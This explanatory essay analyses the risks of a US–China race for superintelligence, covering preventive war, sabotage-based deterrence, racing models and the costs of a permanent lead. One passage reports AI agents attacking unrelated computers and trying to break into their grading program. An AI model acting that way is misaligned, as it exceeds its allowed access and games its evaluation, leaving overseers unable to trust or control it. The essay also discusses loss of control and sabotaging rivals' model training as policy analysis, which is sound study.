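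A preventive war is one a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose a government rates its security today at 100 and expects permanent inferiority to reduce it to 40. A successful attack would leave it at 90, and a failed one at 10. Attacking is the better choice if the chance of success is above about 38%. If the government expected inferiority to leave it at 80, the chance would have to be above about 88%. The temptation to attack therefore depends heavily on what the weaker side expects the leader to do to it.

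Japan in 1941 is a worrying precedent because it attacked after losing access to a vital good. That summer the United States, which supplied about 80% of Japan's oil, cut it off after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan's navy had less than two years' supply. Many Japanese leaders doubted that they could win a long war, but they thought their chances would only get worse, and in December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. But Japan was already fighting in China and needed the oil to continue, whereas chip controls don't threaten to stop China's army within two years.

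Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply the same reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. People who want to race for it usually assume it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. A rival that believed this would see the project as a threat to its survival, and might attack the data centres or chip factories before it was finished. The rival might hope that a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike would not bring nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman cite Amodei's "eternal 1991" as the kind of aim that gives China and Russia reason to worry. They think a rival might hold back if it believed it could still win the race, but a lead that looked permanent would remove that hope.

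Great powers have often considered such attacks and decided against them. American officials discussed crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Today China has hundreds of nuclear warheads, and an attack on either country would be far more dangerous.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also have doubts about whether a preventive war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over something that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. They also worry that a race would make a crisis over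 Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

Jacquelyn Schneider found from war games that fear is much less likely than anger or overconfidence to lead to a pre-emptive attack, according to Alnajar's review of a book on AI and geopolitics edited by Hal Brands. This is somewhat reassuring, but an attempt to shut China out for good could make its leaders angry as well as afraid.

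### Sabotage as a deterrent

The threat of sabotage by rivals might deter any state from trying to dominate AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate, its rivals would discover the project by spying and disable it. They might first secretly corrupt a model's training and, if that failed, bomb the data centre.

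Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep the situation stable, they want governments to say in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside the centres to avoid false alarms.

Critics doubt that a rival could stop a leading AI project by attacking it. Satellites can count missile silos, but as a column in The New Indian Express points out, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The rival might therefore start a war over an ordinary model, or wait until the new AI could defend itself. The damage might also be temporary, because a company can keep copies of its models elsewhere. Around 2009 and 2010, the computer worm Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about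 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium.

Democracies can't count on keeping a permanent lead if a rival can easily sabotage it. If sabotage is hard, a desperate rival might turn to something more violent.

### Racing and losing control

People lose control of an AI system when it pursues aims they did not intend and they can no longer stop or correct it. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing makes this more likely because it leaves less time, money and staff for safety research and encourages secrecy, so fewer outsiders can spot mistakes. Katzke and Futerman add that AI strong enough to defeat a superpower's army would also threaten the country that built it if that country lost control of it.

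In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The incident shows that a leading company can fail to control its systems, but it doesn't show that competition with China caused the failure.

There is better evidence that talk of a race weakens regulation. The Trump administration has cited the danger of losing ground as a reason not to regulate AI. Companies have encouraged this argument, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper ad telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". Weeks later, *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote, warned against bids for AI dominance.

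Good intentions can make racing more attractive. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a developer who thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has an extra incentive to be first. The size of this incentive is the damage from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two developers' chances of building safe AI, as the developer estimates them. If a catastrophe would do 100 units of damage, and a developer gives itself a 90% chance of building safe AI and its rival 70%, the extra incentive is 20 units. Both developers can believe their own AI is safer, although at most one is right.

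In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a state would rather pause than race. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, in which case both states lose C.

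If the leader pauses, the state that is behind will pause too only if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1.

P is the leader's chance of winning if both states pause, and B measures how much a state gains by racing. In one example, B is 1.5 and W is 1. If the two states are level, P is 0.5 and C has to be at least 1.6 for both to pause. If the leader has a 95% chance of winning, C has to be at least 3.9, so the weaker state will pause only if it thinks losing control is almost four times as bad as winning is good. It is harder to persuade than an evenly matched state because racing would raise its chance of winning from 5% to 19%, nearly four times as high, whereas a state with a 50% chance could raise it only to 82%.

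The New Indian Express column uses this model against Amodei's plan to slow down while tightening chip controls. It argues that China would stop racing if it feared a catastrophe more, and that taking away its chips would not have this effect. The formula supports this argument, because with a wider gap China would need to be more afraid before it paused.

But the model also provides a good argument for a lead. A leader with a 95% chance of winning does best to pause, whether or not its rival does. If the leader pauses and the rival races, the chance of losing control is about 3%, compared with 15% if both race. The model leaves out war and sabotage, and assumes that the contest ends when one state wins.

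It also assumes that a comfortable leader will slow down. The United States is ahead in AI, though it may not consider its lead comfortable, and Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb, but it carried on at full speed after American investigators found in late 1944 that Germany had no serious atomic bomb programme. The United States was still at war with Japan, but a government used to racing can easily find another reason to continue.

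### Who would restrain the leader?

A country with unmatched AI could also use it against its own people. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI system powerful enough to dominate other countries would give whoever controlled it similar power at home. If the government built it quickly and in secret, the public would have no say. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power in the United States.

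A permanent lead for democracies would protect freedom only if those countries stayed democratic. Freedom House's score for the United States fell from 94 out of 100 in 2010 to 83 in 2020. That is still far above China's score of 9, but it is a large fall in ten years, and a permanent lead would last much longer. Even a democratic government may resent limits on how it uses AI. In March 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

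Unmatched power can also lead to more wars abroad. Nuno Monteiro calculated in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that the first two decades after the Cold War made up less than 10% of American history but more than 25% of the country's time at war. These wars were much smaller than a war between great powers would have been, but no rival was strong enough to make the United States hesitate before invading Iraq.

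Defenders of a lead can point to the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, when the United States helped rebuild Western Europe and Japan and did not attack the Soviet Union. But the United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948 and could not have been sure of winning a war, whereas powerful AI might make conquest much easier and so more tempting. A better argument for a lead is that if some country is going to have this power anyway, elections, courts and a free press make abuse less likely in the United States than in China.

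### What excluded people would lose

Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of medical progress into 5 to 10. If he is right, keeping the benefits from China would lead to many deaths. Cancer killed about 2.6 million people in China in 2022. If AI could halve that number, about 1.3 million people would die each year for lack of the new treatments. The real number would probably be much smaller, because current chip controls don't cover medicines and Chinese companies could develop many treatments themselves. But more effective controls would make it harder for them to do so.

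Permanent exclusion would hurt Chinese citizens most, yet they have little influence over their government's policies and can't vote their leaders out. It is hard to justify making them suffer for what those leaders do. They might reasonably accept a delay that prevented a war, but it is harder to ask them to accept permanent exclusion in the hope that their government will fall.

Other countries would lose too. Everything Amodei proposes for slowing China would also slow India, according to the New Indian Express column. In October 2026 Schmidt, the historian Niall Ferguson and Lisa Klaassen wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States and China were building AI empires. According to a Bulgarian summary, *Войната за AI могъщество*, countries that rely on a foreign supplier depend on its decisions about price and access, and Washington offers its AI to partners but expects them to observe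 American export restrictions in return.

A permanent lead could also make the leader's moral mistakes permanent. The legal historian Mary Dudziak shows in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000) that competition with the Soviet Union helped persuade American governments to act against racial segregation. In 1952 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that discrimination was helping communist propaganda. Without a rival, the United States would have had one less reason to change. Dominant countries sometimes correct other people's mistakes, as Britain did when its navy suppressed the Atlantic slave trade. But Britain had been one of the largest slave traders until 1807, and nobody could have forced it to stop.

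### The case for staying ahead

People who defend dominance on security grounds think giving it up would be more dangerous than keeping it. Brands writes in his book that US advantage is "the bedrock of stability" in the era of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most mental work). A much weaker rival can't expect to win a war, so it has less reason to start one. In *The War Ledger* (1980), A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler found that the strongest powers had fought major wars with each other only when one was overtaking another. This finding supports having a large, settled lead, but not necessarily trying to create one, because the weaker side may attack while it still can.

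A Chinese lead could also be dangerous. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* describes a scenario in which China uses better AI to break into American banks and erase people's savings. The United States could not hack China in return, because the better AI would also defend China's networks, and nuclear retaliation would be disproportionate. This is a good argument against letting China get far ahead, but a weaker one for American dominance, because the United States could defend its banks if it kept roughly level with China. Bauschard accepts that democracies need enough AI to deter aggression, but asks why anyone assumes the United States would still control AI powerful enough to dominate the world.

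Defenders also hope a lead will leave time for safety. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want the United States to use part of its lead for safety work, and Noahpinion shares Anthropic's view that China is more likely to cooperate if America is comfortably ahead. In AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), Brands adds that an American slowdown would require matching restraint from China.

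A lead might keep AI-enabled dictatorship from spreading. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese facial recognition in years of unrest. Better American AI would not by itself stop these sales, because the customers only need software that works. Democracies could offer cheaper alternatives, but a government that wants to watch its opponents will not buy software that prevents it.

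Finally, defenders say that democracies could share the benefits and withhold the weapons. This would work well for finished products. A country can use a new cancer drug without receiving the AI that designed it, and a coalition could publish instructions for making the drug. The coalition could also sell access to models that refuse military requests. Sharing the power to invent things is much harder, because the chips and models that speed up drug research can also speed up weapons research. China could therefore become healthier and richer while still depending on foreigners for its most important technology.

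These risks depend on how decisive AI turns out to be. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that no single level of AI would give a country a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one. If so, China has little reason to start a war over a democratic lead, but that lead would also give democracies little power over China.

### A lead with an end

Democracies could instead seek a lead that ends on stated conditions. They might promise to lift chip controls once China accepted inspections and limits on the most dangerous AI, and the United States would accept the same limits. According to 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Foreign Affairs* essay, Schmidt and his co-authors also favour agreed limits on models that could carry out extreme cyberattacks or design biological weapons. They admit that compliance would be hard to monitor.

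China would then have a reason to wait. In the race model, a state that expected to share the benefits later would see a smaller winner's advantage (W). If W fell from 1 to 0.5, a rival facing a leader with a 95% chance of winning would pause once C reached 1.5 instead of 3.9. But China would have to believe the promise, so the commitment problem applies here too.

The conditions for ending the controls matter as much as the promise to end them. In November 1941 the United States gave Japan its terms, which included withdrawal from China and Indochina, and Japan's leaders chose war over accepting them. If democracies offered to end the controls only when the Chinese Communist Party gave up its monopoly on power, the Party's leaders would see little difference between that offer and permanent exclusion. Conditions about weapons and safety would be easier to accept, but China could meet them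 without liberalizing, so democracies that settled for them would give up much of the original hope that their lead would change China's government.

If the lead were temporary, Chinese patients would still suffer from the delay, but they would not be shut out permanently, and the leader's mistakes would be less likely to last. The danger of abuse at home would change least, because even a brief period of unmatched AI might be long enough for a coup. As the lead neared its end, the United States might also fear being overtaken, which would give it its own reason to attack or sabotage China's AI projects.
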